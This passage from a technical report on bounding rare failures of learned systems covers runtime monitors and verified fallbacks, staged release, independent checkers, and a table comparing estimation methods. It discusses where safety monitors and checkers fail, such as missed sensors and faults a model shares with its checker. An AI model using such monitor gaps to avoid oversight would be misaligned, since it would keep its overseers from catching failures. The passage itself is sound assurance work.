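If the monitor brakes whenever an obstacle is 50 metres away, the car will stop in time whatever the learned controller does. On ice that lets the car slow by only 2 m/s each second, the car would need 110 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s. The guarantee also fails if the sensors miss the obstacle.

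A fallback lowers the frequency of failures and can make that frequency easier to measure. If the fallback has to take over from the learned controller once in 1,000 hours and fails in one takeover in 10,000, the system fails once in ten million hours. Showing this directly would take about 30 million hours of operation without a failure. Testing the fallback alone takes about 30,000 takeovers without a failure, but the test situations must resemble those the learned controller will create in operation.

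Fallbacks protect only what their designers specify. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most driving fallbacks guard against immediate dangers such as collisions, not against commands that make the journey impossible to complete. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) accepts that ensuring safety may reduce performance. For a general chatbot, the only obvious counterparts to braking are refusing and giving a fixed reply, and either can be harmful in an emergency.

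Releasing a model to only a few users at first limits the number of early uses. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of any failure in the first 1,000 uses is at most 1%. If losses have a power-law tail, the largest of $N$ losses typically grows like $N^{1/\text{tail index}}$. With a tail index of 2, cutting the number of uses by a factor of 100 therefore makes the largest loss about a tenth as large. This protection fails if one use can affect everybody, or if early users differ from later ones.

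Independent checks also reduce how often failures go undetected. If a model fails once in 1,000 outputs and a checker catches 99% of the failures, one output in 100,000 is an undetected failure. But if the checker learned from similar data and misses half of the failures, the rate is one in 2,000. To reduce the faults that a model and its checker share, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours combining different algorithms or types of sensor over duplicating components. According to *GURU* (2026), using different designs is also the nuclear industry's established defence against software faults in digital control systems.

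### The main methods compared

The table compares the main ways to estimate or bound rare failures. Here $p$ is the failure rate to rule out, $\alpha$ the target level, and $B$ the largest possible loss.

| Method | What it estimates or bounds | Main assumptions | Data needed | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests without failures | Failure rate | Independent tests that resemble use | About $3/p$ tests | Failures that arrive together; new conditions |
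| Extreme value theory | Frequency of errors larger than any seen | The tail keeps its fitted shape | No fixed number; uncertainty grows with distance beyond the data | A missing kind of input; a change in the tail |
| Importance sampling and splitting | Failure rate | Known sampling probabilities; a route to every important failure | Often grows slowly as failures get rarer | A region of failures that the sampler misses |
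| Split conformal prediction | Average rate of errors above a threshold | Exchangeable data | At least $1/\alpha-1$ examples | Shifts; failures concentrated in one group |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss | Exchangeable data; bounded losses that never rise with caution | At least $B/\alpha-1$ examples | Shifts; losses above $B$ |
| Formal verification | Any violation of a property on a set of inputs | Correct property, verifier and arithmetic | No examples, but computation can grow exponentially with network size | Inputs outside the set; harms the property leaves out |
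| Randomised smoothing | Changes of class within a radius | Noise of a known distribution | Thousands of runs per input, rising steeply with the radius | Larger or different changes; a stable wrong answer |
| Verified fallback | Frequency of dangerous states | Correct sensors, physics and switching rule | About $3/p$ successful rescues, with $p$ the fallback's own failure rate | Conditions that defeat the monitor or the fallback |
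| Caps on outputs and uses | Severity and number of exposures | The cap limits the actual harm | None | Small outputs with large effects; harm that adds up |
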